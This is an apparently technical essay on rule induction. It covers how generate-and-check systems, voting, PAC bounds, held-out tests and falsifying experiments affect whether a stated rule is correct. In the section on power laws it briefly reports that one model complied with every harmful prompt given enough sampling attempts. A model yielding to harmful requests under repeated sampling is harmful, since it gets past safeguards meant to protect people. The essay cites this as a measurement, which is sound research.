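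Another option is to take whichever tied candidate the generator ranked higher. A program does this by default if it goes down the list and replaces its current choice only when it finds a higher score. The ranking reflects which rules were common in the solved games. This helps if the new games resemble the solved ones, but it works against unfamiliar phrases such as "exactly 2".

The system can also let several rules vote on each new label instead of choosing one rule. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied this on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Their system writes candidate rules as Python programs. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the known examples gave a wrong answer on the new grid, and they estimated that a majority vote would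 prevent about half of those errors.

Liu and Cropper also give imperfect rules a vote. Each rule's weight is proportional to

(hit rate)² × exp(−0.0017 × (errors + length)).

With these settings, the three rules that the generator proposed in the eight-row game get weights of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24. On row 2, the two wrong rules have a combined weight of 0.57 and outvote the right one, so the vote mislabels a known example that the best candidate labels correctly. Liu and Cropper chose these settings for their own tasks, and their pool contains only rules that were the best found so far at some point in the search. Still, any vote can make this error when many of the candidates share a mistake.

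Voting helped little when the selection criterion was already sound, adding 0.2 percentage points with errors first and 0.5 with the sum. It added 11.8 points with a third criterion, which minimises missed positive examples before anything else and so ranks a rule that labels every example positive above a good rule that misses one positive example. Voting therefore seems mainly to make up for a poor criterion. Including several equally good best rules in the pool, the case closest to a tie, changed accuracy by only 0.03 points on average.

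Voting also doesn't produce a single stated rule, which was the purpose of the procedure. In *Playing ZendoWorld*, one agent kept a weighted pool of possible rules, and it labelled scenes best but rarely found the rule. Such a pool can predict well even if none of its rules is right.

### Lopsided labels

Suppose 28 of the 32 known rows have the label "no". The Odeen grammar allows the sentence "zero red and at least 1 red", which is false of every row. It therefore labels every row "no" and scores 28/32, or 87.5%, without explaining anything. A more informative rule that gets three of the four "yes" rows and 24 of the 28 "no" rows right scores lower, at 27/32.

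One remedy is to compute the hit rate separately for each label and average the two. The contradictory sentence then scores (0 + 1)/2, or 50%, and the more informative rule scores (0.75 + 0.857)/2, or about 80%. But each "yes" row now counts seven times as much as each "no" row, so a single checker error on a "yes" row can decide the outcome.

Norelli and colleagues reduced this problem by how they chose the known rows. The first ten are pairs of similar rows with opposite labels, so each label occurs at least five times and a constant answer can score at most 27/32. The image task of Andreas and colleagues had no such protection. All four known pictures were positive examples, so a description loose enough to fit any picture would have got a perfect count. The generator kept such descriptions out because it had learned from specific ones.

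### The CRN against the end-to-end models

In the main experiment, Norelli and colleagues trained all three systems on 1,438 rules with 1,000 rows each and tested them on the 1,132 new games.

| | CRN | Conscious empiricist | Radical empiricist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won (NRS) | 77.7% | 22.5% | 15.6% |
| New rows labelled correctly | 98.0% | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| Stated rule equivalent to the true one | 73.7% | 3.5% | states no rule |
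| Games won among the 72 with "exactly 2" | 40% | 4% | 0% |

The CRN won 880 games. With this many games, the sampling error is about 2.5 points either way, far less than the gap between the systems. For the 72 "exactly 2" games, the error is about 11 points, so the 40% is rough, but the CRN still clearly leads.

On average, the CRN mislabelled about 24 of the 1,176 new rows per game, while the end-to-end models mislabelled 112 and 120. Even if all of the CRN's errors fell in the 252 games it lost, it would still have labelled about 91% of the rows in those games correctly, roughly the end-to-end models' accuracy across all games. So when the CRN picks a wrong rule, it is usually close to the correct one.

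The end-to-end models made mistakes even on simple rules. When the rule was "at least 2 pyramids pointing down", the CRN found it and labelled every new row correctly. The conscious empiricist produced "at least 1 pyramid touching touching" and got 76% of the labels right, and the radical empiricist got 72%.

### What explains the gap

Unlike the CRN, the conscious empiricist has no way to test the rules it writes. It has the same kinds of parts as the CRN's generator, plus one that predicts labels. Norelli reports about the same number of weights for both models, so the number of weights doesn't explain the gap between them.

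Another measurement by Norelli and colleagues suggests that checking candidates against the known examples matters a great deal. When they widened the conscious empiricist's beam search from 1 sentence to 300, its stated rule was still right only 7% of the time. The CRN's stated rule was right 35% of the time with 10 candidates and 77% with 300. Without a checker, a wider search can only find sentences to which the model assigns a higher probability, and the true rule was usually not one of them. Scoring the conscious empiricist's 300 sentences with the CRN's checker would be a more direct test. The comparison is also uneven because the CRN uses more computation per game.

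The CRN's lead over the better end-to-end model depends on the training data. It is largest in the main experiment, at 55 points. With 10,000 rows per rule it is 46 points, in three of the other training regimes it is between 23 and 26, and in the smallest it disappears. Training the end-to-end models to write rules did not always help them. With 1,438 rules and 100 rows per rule, the conscious empiricist won 12.5% of games and the radical empiricist won 16.3%.

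A more important limitation is that Odeen suits systems that state rules. A sentence in a small artificial language determines every label, so a solver that searches such sentences is searching a set that contains the rule. ARC has no such guarantee, and the two approaches performed much more similarly on it. Li and colleagues trained one model to write programs and another to predict the answer directly, using the same starting language model and training problems for both. The program writer solved 18.8% of the test puzzles and the direct predictor 15.3%. When the training problems came from a weaker language model, the direct predictor did better, solving 13.5% to the program writer's 11.1%.

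The two models also solved mostly different puzzles, even when Li and colleagues retrained them from different random starting points. Programs did better on puzzles that required exact computation or combined several concepts, and direct prediction did better on fuzzier visual ones. A combined system, which used a program if one fitted all the known examples and otherwise predicted directly, solved 26.5%. The competition report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes the same pattern, with the best entries of each kind scoring around 40% and all the top entries combining the two. So direct prediction is a useful fallback when no rule fits and labels matter more than explanations.

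The networks in the Odeen comparison were also very small, and an explicit search may help a weak model more than a strong one. *Playing ZendoWorld* compares an agent that prompts a model for rules with one that uses the same model to extract concepts and then searches for a program that fits. When the agents received exact descriptions of the scenes instead of images, the search agent won more games than the prompting agent with three of the four models. With Gemma 4, for example, it won 56.4% of games, against 33.6% for prompting. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the four at prompting, it won slightly fewer, 54.3% against 58.6%.

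## What a perfect score proves, and which examples to test on

Without row 2 of the eight-row game, "exactly 1 red pyramid" and "at least 1 red pyramid" both score 7/7, although they give opposite labels to any new row with two red pyramids.

How much a perfect hit rate proves depends on the examples. It is strong evidence for a rule if someone picked the examples to exclude every rival rule, or if there are so many random examples that a bad rule would almost certainly have failed on at least one.

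### Examples that leave only one rule

In machine learning, the version space is the set of rules that fit every known example. If those examples form a separating set, all the rules in the version space mean the same thing, so a perfect score from a reliable checker proves the rule correct.

Norelli and colleagues started each separating set with pairs of similar rows that have opposite labels, a common strategy among human Zendo players. Rows 1 and 2 of the eight-row game are such a pair. A red pyramid with a blue block is a "yes", and adding a second red pyramid makes it a "no", so the number of red pyramids must matter. After ten such rows, the researchers chose the other 22 to remove any remaining ambiguity. A solver could not do this itself, because it would need to know the secret rule.

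Labeling any one row in Odeen eliminates 40% to 60% of the 24,794 rules, because every row satisfies between 10,000 and 14,000 of them. If each further label halved the remainder, 14 labels would be enough to identify a rule's meaning, since the grammar can express at most 15,092 meanings and 2¹⁴ = 16,384. But the rules that remain after the early labels tend to be similar, and most rows no longer separate them. If two rules disagree on 1% of rows, a random row has a 1% chance of separating them.

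The guarantee also covers only rules that the language can express. "An odd number of red pyramids" fits all eight rows of the example game, but it differs from "exactly 1 red pyramid" on a row with three. Odeen's grammar has no word for "odd", so this rule doesn't count as a rival there, though it would in ordinary English.

Real data come with no such guarantee, because nobody knows the true rule in advance or can list every competing rule. Even puzzle designers, who do know the rule, overlook ambiguities. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 grid puzzles in the style of ARC, each with a program that fixes its rule. When they reviewed the puzzles by hand, 6.2% had ambiguous examples or an inconsistent rule and needed correcting.

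*SILICA* (2026), a test in which solvers work out an invented language from a dictionary and sample sentences, includes a short proof about ambiguous evidence. If two rules fit all the evidence but give different answers to a question, no solver, however capable, can guarantee the right answer. The solver sees the same evidence whichever rule is true, so any answer it gives would be wrong in one of the two cases. It can still be sure of an answer when all the rules that fit the evidence agree on it. In the seven-row game, for example, a new row with one red pyramid is a "yes" under either rule.

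A solver can fail to find the rule even when given a separating set. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four language models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a rule, after verifying that only one rule of the permitted form fitted them. The models often predicted new labels accurately but did poorly at stating the rule, tending to include attributes that had no effect on the label. Any wrong rule of the permitted form would mislabel at least one example, so a reliable checker would have caught these mistakes.

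### What random examples prove

Suppose the known examples are a random sample instead. Let e be the fraction of all cases that a candidate rule gets wrong. The rule has a 1 − e chance of being right on one random example, and so a chance of

(1 − e)ᵏ

of being right on k independent ones. If there are t candidates and each is wrong on at least a fraction e of cases, the expected number with a perfect score is at most t(1 − e)ᵏ. This holds even if the candidates closely resemble one another, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent.

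The table applies this to 32 examples and 300 candidates, the numbers in the main Odeen experiment. The last column is explained below.

| Share of cases the rule gets wrong (e) | Chance of passing 32 random examples | Expected passes if all 300 candidates are this bad | Examples sufficient to exclude all such rules, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 217 | 870 |
| 5% | 19% | 58 | 174 |
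| 10% | 3.4% | 10 | 87 |
| 20% | 0.08% | 0.24 | 44 |

Testing on 32 random examples will usually reject a rule that is badly wrong, but it can often miss one that is only slightly wrong. The CRN's wrong rule about touching pyramids, for instance, mislabelled 5% of the new examples, and a rule with that error rate would pass 32 random examples about one time in five.

To find a sufficient number of examples, choose a small probability d and require that t(1 − e)ᵏ be no larger than d. Because 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), it is enough that t × exp(−ek) ≤ d. Taking logarithms gives

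k ≥ (ln t + ln(1/d)) / e.

With t = 300 and e = d = 0.05, the formula gives (5.70 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 174 examples. There is then at most a 5% chance that any candidate wrong on 5% or more of cases gets a perfect score. Doubling the number of candidates, t, adds only 14 examples, while halving the error threshold, e, doubles the total.

The bound comes from *Occam's razor* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1987). It is part of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a theory founded by Leslie Valiant. In the formula, d determines how probable the guarantee is and e how approximate. The tutorial *occams razor and pac learning* (2014) explains the 1987 paper's title by pointing out that a perfect score means more when the winning rule comes from a smaller set of possible rules.

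This is a reason to prefer short rules, since there are fewer short sentences than long ones. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁵ strings of five words and 10⁶⁰ strings of twenty. With e = d = 0.05, the formula requires about 750 examples if the rule may be any five-word string, and about 2,800 if it may be any twenty-word string. Most of these strings are nonsense, so both figures are too high, but allowing longer rules still increases the number of examples needed.

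The bound requires the set of rules to be fixed before anyone looks at the sample (Velegkas, 2018, lecture slides). Using t = 300 breaks this condition because the generator reads the known examples before it writes its candidates. In the extreme case, the generator could fit examples so well that all 300 candidates pass, including the wrong ones, and their perfect scores would prove very little.

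The safe choice for t is therefore the number of rules the generator could have written. For the Odeen grammar, that is 24,794, which is 83 times the earlier count but raises the number of examples needed only from 174 to 263. With only 32 examples, the difference matters. If every rule in the grammar were wrong on 20% of cases, about 20 would be expected to pass all 32 examples, compared with 0.24 under the earlier count.

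This arithmetic applies when the same procedure is used on data collected without knowledge of the rule. It doesn't apply to the Odeen test, where the 32 known rows were chosen deliberately and do much better than random ones.

### Testing on fresh examples

A simpler remedy is to hold some examples back, using them neither to generate candidates nor to choose among them. The system then tests only the chosen rule on these examples, so t = 1 however many candidates it considered earlier. A rule that is wrong on 5% of cases has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 random examples without a miss, so 59 held-out examples are enough for the guarantee that required 263 before.

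The held-out set works this way only once. If the rule fails and the system looks for another, it has used the held-out set to help choose the second rule. After enough attempts, some wrong rule will pass by luck.

Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, test each new attempt on a new and larger set of inputs. Their system, pacX, describes a trained model's decisions with a logical formula. A synthesizer, a program that searches for formulas, proposes one that fits all the examples collected so far. A verifier then draws random inputs and compares the model's decisions on them with the formula's. If any decisions differ, pacX adds those inputs to the synthesizer's examples and starts the next round. Otherwise, it returns the formula.

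In round i, the number of random inputs is

(i × ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e, rounded up.

With e = d = 0.05, that is 74 inputs in the first round, 88 in the second and 199 in the tenth. These sizes give a bad formula at most a d/2ⁱ chance of passing in round i. The bounds d/2, d/4, d/8 and so on add up to less than d, however many rounds there are. So with probability at least 1 − d, any formula pacX returns is wrong on less than a fraction e of inputs.

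Each rejection adds an example that every later formula must fit, so pacX never proposes the same formula twice. If the grammar allows only finitely many formulas, pacX must eventually either return one or report that none fits.

The guarantee holds only for the kind of inputs the verifier draws. A formula could be badly wrong about a type of input that makes up 1% of the sample and still meet a 5% error limit. pacX also depends on getting as many labels as it needs, which is easy when a trained model supplies them and hard when each label requires a laboratory experiment.

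When labels are few, holding some back leaves fewer for finding the rule and provides only a weak test. If a system keeps ten of its 32 random examples for the final test, a rule that is wrong on 20% of cases still has an 11% chance of passing, and one that is wrong on 5% has a 60% chance. Holding rows back from a separating set can do more harm than good, because the remaining rows may no longer separate the rules. This happened in the eight-row game after removing just one row.

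### Right labels from wrong rules

A held-out test measures how often a rule gives the right label. Even this score can mislead if the aim is to find the true rule, as the results of *Playing ZendoWorld* show. In its main experiment, each agent plays five games for each of 28 hidden rules. A game begins with one scene that follows the rule and one that doesn't. On each turn, the agent builds a scene and predicts its label, and may guess the rule only if the prediction was right. If the guess is wrong, the agent sees a scene that the guess and the true rule label differently. The game ends when the agent finds the rule or has seen 30 scenes.

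The agent that labelled scenes most accurately won only 22 of its 140 games. The 19 human participants labelled scenes barely better than chance but won 44 of their 60 games, which covered a subset of six rules. The label accuracies are not directly comparable, because a player can score well by building scenes much like those it has already seen, and learn almost nothing from them.

The agents also guessed rules that conflicted with scenes they had already seen. Over all games, people's guesses fitted about 90% of the scenes they had seen so far. For two of the three kinds of agent built on general-purpose models, the figure was below 80% for most of the game. Some of these conflicts may come from misreading the images, but an accurate checker that rejected any rule that conflicted with a known scene would have blocked many of these guesses.

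A rule can also fit every known example, give the right answer on a new one, and still not be the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple grid puzzles. They asked three models to state the rule and produce the output grid, then judged each rule by hand.

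In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the least frequent colours, sorting them by the arbitrary code numbers that represent them in text, and returning the second. Its rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer on the test grid.

When the models received the grids as text, about 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because Beger and colleagues could not classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People also saw pictures instead of code numbers, so they could not use this shortcut.

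Calling a rule "unintended" is a judgement about what the designer meant, and Beger and colleagues do not count such rules as errors. The examples fit both the intended rule and Claude's, so the solver could not use them to tell the two apart. One more example, in which the middle colour was not second in the sorted list, would have ruled out Claude's version.

Labels can also make a solver look worse than it is. When o3 received the grids as images, it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of puzzles but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%. In some puzzles, then, it found the right rule but failed to apply it correctly, which this procedure requires for checking candidates.

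Testing on more new examples per puzzle exposes many of the lucky answers. Mondorf and colleagues used ten test inputs for each puzzle. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the inputs right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. With only one test input per puzzle, Qwen3.5-27B would have appeared to solve almost two thirds of them.

### Tests that can prove a guess wrong

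A solver that can ask for new labels can look for the missing examples itself. Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task from 1960 is the classic study of how people do this, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with language models. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a secret rule. They could propose other triples, hear whether each one followed the rule, and announce the rule when they felt ready. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

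Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. They then try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes". Every triple that fits their guess also fits the true rule, so they can keep testing such triples forever without learning that the guess is wrong. A triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, would reveal the mistake.

Six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try, and 21 eventually did. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that didn't fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for the other participants.

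Psychologists call a test that fits the current guess a positive test and one that doesn't fit it a negative test. Whether negative tests are better depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, though Wason's result is often taken as an argument for them. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible cases, following a 1987 analysis by Klayman and Ha. The examples here use Odeen rules.

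| The guess is | Guess | True rule | What can prove the guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Exactly 1 red pyramid | At least 1 red pyramid | A negative test that gets a "yes" |
| Too broad | At least 1 red pyramid | Exactly 1 red pyramid | A positive test that gets a "no" |
| Partly overlapping | At least 1 red pyramid | At least 1 blue pyramid | Either |
| Entirely separate | Zero red | At least 1 red | Either |

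A row with two red pyramids settles the top two cases. It is a negative test of "exactly 1" and a positive test of "at least 1". A solver doesn't know whether its guess is too narrow or too broad, so it needs both kinds of test.

Bertolazzi and colleagues designed FalsifyBench so that the first examples suggest a rule that is too narrow. For example, the player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a *Tarsius glis*, which are all vertebrates, when the secret rule is the wider category "animal". The player then has 20 turns to propose other sets of three or state the rule. Over 100 games, the best of 12 language models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule 75% of the time. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it 41% of the time.

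Models that relied more on positive tests won less often. The rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.779 across the 12 models. Positive testing was still associated with failure when Bertolazzi and colleagues analysed the 1,200 individual games and allowed for differences between models. This makes it less likely that the correlation arose only because stronger models are better at everything, including choosing tests.

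The benchmark's design favours this result. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, and only a negative test can help when the guess is too narrow. Positive tests would work better on a benchmark where first guesses tended to be too broad. Another problem, besides testing, was that GPT-5.2-Chat had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as all the names starting with the same letter, in 92% of the games it lost.

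Jhaveri and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of tests matters, because they changed how models chose them. In one prompt, they told the model to take a property of its last triple and try the opposite. In another, they told it to state two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. In the six models that reasoned at length before answering, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the five that answered directly, the "opposites" prompt helped a little, but the two-rule prompt lowered the average from 19% to 13%.

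### Choosing the most informative example

With several candidate rules in hand, there is a more precise way to choose a test than trying to break the current favourite. Give each surviving rule a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and let p be the total weight of the rules that predict "yes" for some new example. If the rules make definite predictions, the expected information gain from learning that example's label is

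−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

It is 1 bit when the rules split evenly and 0 when they all agree.

If the three candidates in the eight-row game have equal weight, p is 2/3 for row 2, because two of them predict "yes", and the gain is 0.92 bits. Only one predicts "yes" for row 3, so p is 1/3 and the gain is again 0.92 bits. All three agree on the other six rows, so those rows provide no information about which candidate is right.

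Some rules include numbers that must be estimated, such as a threshold, and give probabilities instead of definite labels. The expected information gain is then the mutual information between the new label and everything unknown about the rule, which is how much learning the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the rule. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits this into information about which kind of model is right and information about its numbers. For example, an experiment may be excellent for estimating a threshold but not help decide whether the rule has one.

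Finding the best example to test is often harder than scoring one. ZendoWorld allows about 10¹⁸ scenes, too many to try them all. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a system tested on Zendo, among other tasks. A language model suggests a limited number of experiments, and the system picks the one with the highest expected information gain.

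This works only if the candidate rules and the suggested experiments are good. *Playing ZendoWorld* measured the information gain of the scenes each agent built when it received exact descriptions instead of images. The strongest agent, the program synthesis system with a hand-written rule language, builds a scene on which its two leading candidates disagree. Its scenes averaged 0.542 bits, compared with 0.392 bits for random scenes. The three agents driven by a language model did worse than random. The best of them averaged 0.245 bits, and the other two averaged less than 0.2.

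One of those three agents did choose the scene with the highest expected gain from ten suggestions, according to its own weighted pool of rules. But a scene can't get credit for separating the leading rule from a serious rival if the pool contains no such rival. Also, 26% of this agent's scenes were exact copies of earlier ones. The comparison somewhat favours the program synthesis system, because *Playing ZendoWorld* calculates the gain from the 20 most probable rules in a hand-written language much like the one that system uses. This advantage doesn't explain why the other agents scored below random scenes.

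The clearest comparison between chosen and random tests comes from a much smaller world. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) had a program learn the meanings of six invented words by showing scenes to a speaker and noting which words it used. There were 32 scenes and 32 possible meanings for each word. Before accepting a meaning, the program had to predict correctly, for several more scenes, whether the speaker would use the word. It picked these scenes either at random or to split the remaining meanings as evenly as possible.

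The program accepted at least one wrong meaning in 12 of 50 runs with random scenes, but in none with chosen scenes. The chosen scenes were harder to pass, so at first the program also learned slightly fewer correct meanings, an average of 4.06 out of six compared with 4.18 for random scenes. A second round of tests for the unresolved words raised the average for chosen scenes to 4.72, still with no wrong meanings, and took about six extra exchanges per run. When the second round used random scenes, the average reached only 4.36, and one of the ten meanings it added was wrong.

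This setting is unusually easy for the method because the list of possible meanings is complete and the speaker makes no mistakes. Cordella and Cappelli relaxed both conditions. They added words whose meanings were not on the list and had a language model propose rules for them. The program accepted a rule only if it fitted the record and passed fresh tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger of the two proposers, recovered 72% of these words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 18%. The program accepted no wrong rules from either model. When the speaker had an error rate of 2% per word, the program still accepted no wrong meanings. At 10%, it mostly left words unresolved.

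Examples chosen because the candidates disagree on them are worse than random ones at exposing a mistake that all the candidates share, because such a mistake produces no disagreement. The chosen examples are also not a random sample, so the bound on chance fits doesn't apply to them. A system that can obtain new labels should therefore use most of them on examples that divide its candidates, and keep a random set, untouched until the end, to test the remaining candidate.

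## How many candidates to generate

The search budget t is the number of candidate rules generated for one game. A larger t increases accuracy but takes more computation. Anyone running a CRN can change t without retraining either network. At the largest useful t, the search is exhaustive and tests every sentence in the language.

### What a larger budget costs

Each candidate takes one generator call, plus one checker call per known example. With b known examples and s new rows to label, a game costs

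t generator calls + (t × b + s) checker calls.

In Odeen, b is 32 and s is 1,176. With ten candidates, the checker makes 320 calls to score them and 1,176 to label the new rows. With 300 candidates, scoring takes 9,600 calls. Exhaustive search needs no generator, but scoring all 24,794 rules takes 793,408 calls. Norelli and colleagues timed all three on one graphics card.

| Search budget (t) | Checker calls per game | Time per game | Games won (NRS) |
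|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,496 | 0.43 s | 35% |
| 300 | 10,776 | 0.79 s | 81% |
| All 24,794 rules | 794,584 | 47.9 s | 99% |

The scores match those of the CRN trained on 10,000 rows per rule, so the win rate with 300 candidates is 81% here, compared with 77.7% in the main experiment.

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 300 gains 46 points and adds about a third of a second per game. Using all the candidates gains another 18 points but adds 47 seconds per game, which increases the time for all 1,132 test games from 15 minutes to 15 hours.

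With only ten candidates (t = 10), the CRN wins 35% of games, the same as the better end-to-end model, which took 0.15 seconds. The CRN therefore needs to search through more candidates to win more games than that model, though even at t = 10 it states the right rule far more often.

The 99% also shows that the checker almost never picked a wrong rule over the true one when every rule in the grammar was a candidate. So in nearly all the games lost at t = 300, the generator did not propose the true rule.

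Exhaustive search is possible only because Odeen's language is small enough to list all its sentences. At the measured speed of about 60 microseconds per checker call, testing every five-word string from a 1,000-word vocabulary on 32 examples would take about 60,000 years per game.

A program can save some of this work by dropping a candidate as soon as it has missed more rows than the best one so far. Each row eliminates about half of Odeen's rules, so once the program has found a perfect fit, it would drop most of the others within a few rows. The saving is smaller for the generator's own candidates, which tend to resemble the true rule.

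### Why returns diminish

Generator recall is the share of games in which a correct rule is among the candidates. Norelli reports that the CRN finds over 60% of correct explanations within the first 50 candidates and over 80% within the first 300. The phrase "of correct explanations" is ambiguous, but the plotted quantity is rule accuracy, a share of all games.

Another result supports that reading. The CRN won 80.1% of games with the hand-written checker, a score that depends almost entirely on the generator. With the learned checker, it stated the right rule slightly less often, in 77% of games, probably because it sometimes chose a garbled sentence that scored just as well.

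On these figures, each of the first ten candidates adds about 3.5 percentage points, each of the next 40 about 0.6, and each of the next 250 about 0.08.

Returns would diminish much later if all games were equally hard, so that every draw from the generator had the same chance p of being right. The chance of at least one success in t draws would then be 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. Solving 35% of games at t = 10 implies that p is about 4.2%, and at that rate the system would solve practically every game by t = 300.

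Suppose instead that p is 10% in half of the games and 0.25% in the other half. These values are invented, but they fit the results much better.

| Search budget (t) | All games equally hard | Half easy, half hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 34% | 35% |
| 50 | 88% | 56% | over 60% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 76% | 77% |

The first few dozen candidates solve nearly all the easy games, and after that only the hard ones remain.

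Generating more candidates can help a language model less than its average success rate suggests. Iyengar (2026) notes in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

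Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what happens when difficulty varies continuously. On any single problem, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially. But if enough problems have a success chance close to zero, the average over all problems improves much more slowly, following a power law:

−log(share solved) ≈ a × t⁻ᶜ.

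The exponent c depends on how many very hard problems there are. If there are none, the curve does not follow a power law. For example, one model that Schaeffer and colleagues examined complied with every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

Fitting this formula to the CRN's 35% and 77% gives c = 0.41. The fitted formula predicts 58% at t = 50, close to the reported figure. A rough extrapolation from the two fitted points suggests that reaching 90% would take about 2,800 candidates.

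These calculations assume independent draws, so they are only a reference point for the CRN, which generates candidates by beam search. Beam search lists different sentences in approximate order of probability, so whether the list includes the true rule depends on the rule's rank. A rule with a probability of 1 in 400 can rank no lower than 400th, because at most 400 sentences can be that probable. A list of the 400 most probable sentences would therefore always include it, while 400 independent draws would miss it 37% of the time. Beam search falls somewhat short of a perfect ranking because it can discard a probable sentence after its first few words.

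Norelli and colleagues also expect generating many candidates to protect against tampering. If someone altered the known examples so that the true rule dropped from fifth place to, say, 200th, the CRN would still find it among 300 candidates. They did not test this, and the argument assumes that the true rule still fits the altered examples, which it wouldn't if someone had flipped a label.

Generating more candidates helps only if there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad. In the 2017 string-editing experiment, the gain from 66% to 80% came from using a checker to choose among 100 candidates. Andreas and colleagues saw a similar gain, from 60% to 76%, in the version that used regular expressions. The end-to-end model in Odeen has no checker, so widening its search took four times as long and brought no gain.

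Adding a second generator may not help much either, since different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures were independent.

### When wrong candidates pass

In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a language model solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The software's own tests served as the checker.

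The MATH problems had no such tests. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But the system still had to pick one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. A right answer that appears a few times in 10,000 can't win a majority vote, and the best result from these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

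To see how an imperfect checker limits the search, let f be the chance that it accepts a wrong candidate, and assume that it always accepts a right one. The chance that it accepts any given candidate is then

q = p + f(1 − p).

If the system returns the first accepted candidate, its chance of returning the right rule within t draws is

(p/q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ).

Iyengar derives a general version that also covers checkers that reject some right answers. The first factor, p/q, is the share of accepted candidates that are right. The second factor approaches 1 as t grows. Because p/q doesn't depend on t, generating more candidates can't raise the success rate above p/q.

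This limit is much lower in hard games. With f = 1%, 92% of accepted candidates are right when p is 10%, but only 20% when p is 0.25%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same formula to show that a weaker generator makes a given checker less trustworthy. The outcomes for the earlier mixture of easy and hard games are as follows.

| Search budget (t) | Right rule | Wrong rule | No candidate accepted |
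|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 8% | 60% |
| 50 | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| 300 | 56% | 43% | 1% |

Generating 300 candidates instead of 50 adds about 5 percentage points of right answers and 20 of wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, 50 candidates is the better choice.

The CRN returns the candidate with the most hits rather than the first one accepted, but this doesn't remove the limit. With enough candidates, one will eventually score 32/32, and success then depends on how many of the candidates with perfect scores are right. In Odeen nearly all of them are, because of the separating set and an accurate checker, so even exhaustive search does no harm. It could do harm with random examples or a poor checker.

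Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a short set of tests, then used a much longer set to check whether those programs were correct. In some cases, a weaker model could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of its accepted programs were wrong.

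They also explain why the risk grows during the search. Their model uses values observed for Llama 3.1 8B, which solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. After the tests reject one program, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%. The table gives the chances on each attempt when the tests have rejected all earlier ones.

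| Attempt | Tests accept a right program | Tests accept a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. In experiments where the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. These figures don't count the computation used, so the limit on attempts comes entirely from wrong answers.

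A stronger generator changes the checker's error rate too. Iyengar found that the short tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so its passing programs are still more likely to be right. But f has to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

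### More candidates or more checking?

Checking a candidate sometimes takes more work than generating it. Andreas and colleagues also tested their method on a treasure hunt, in which each candidate described where to dig. The only way to score a description was to have an agent follow it and see how much treasure the agent found. They split 1,000 trial runs among 100 candidates, ten for each. Doubling the number of candidates would have left only five runs to score each one.

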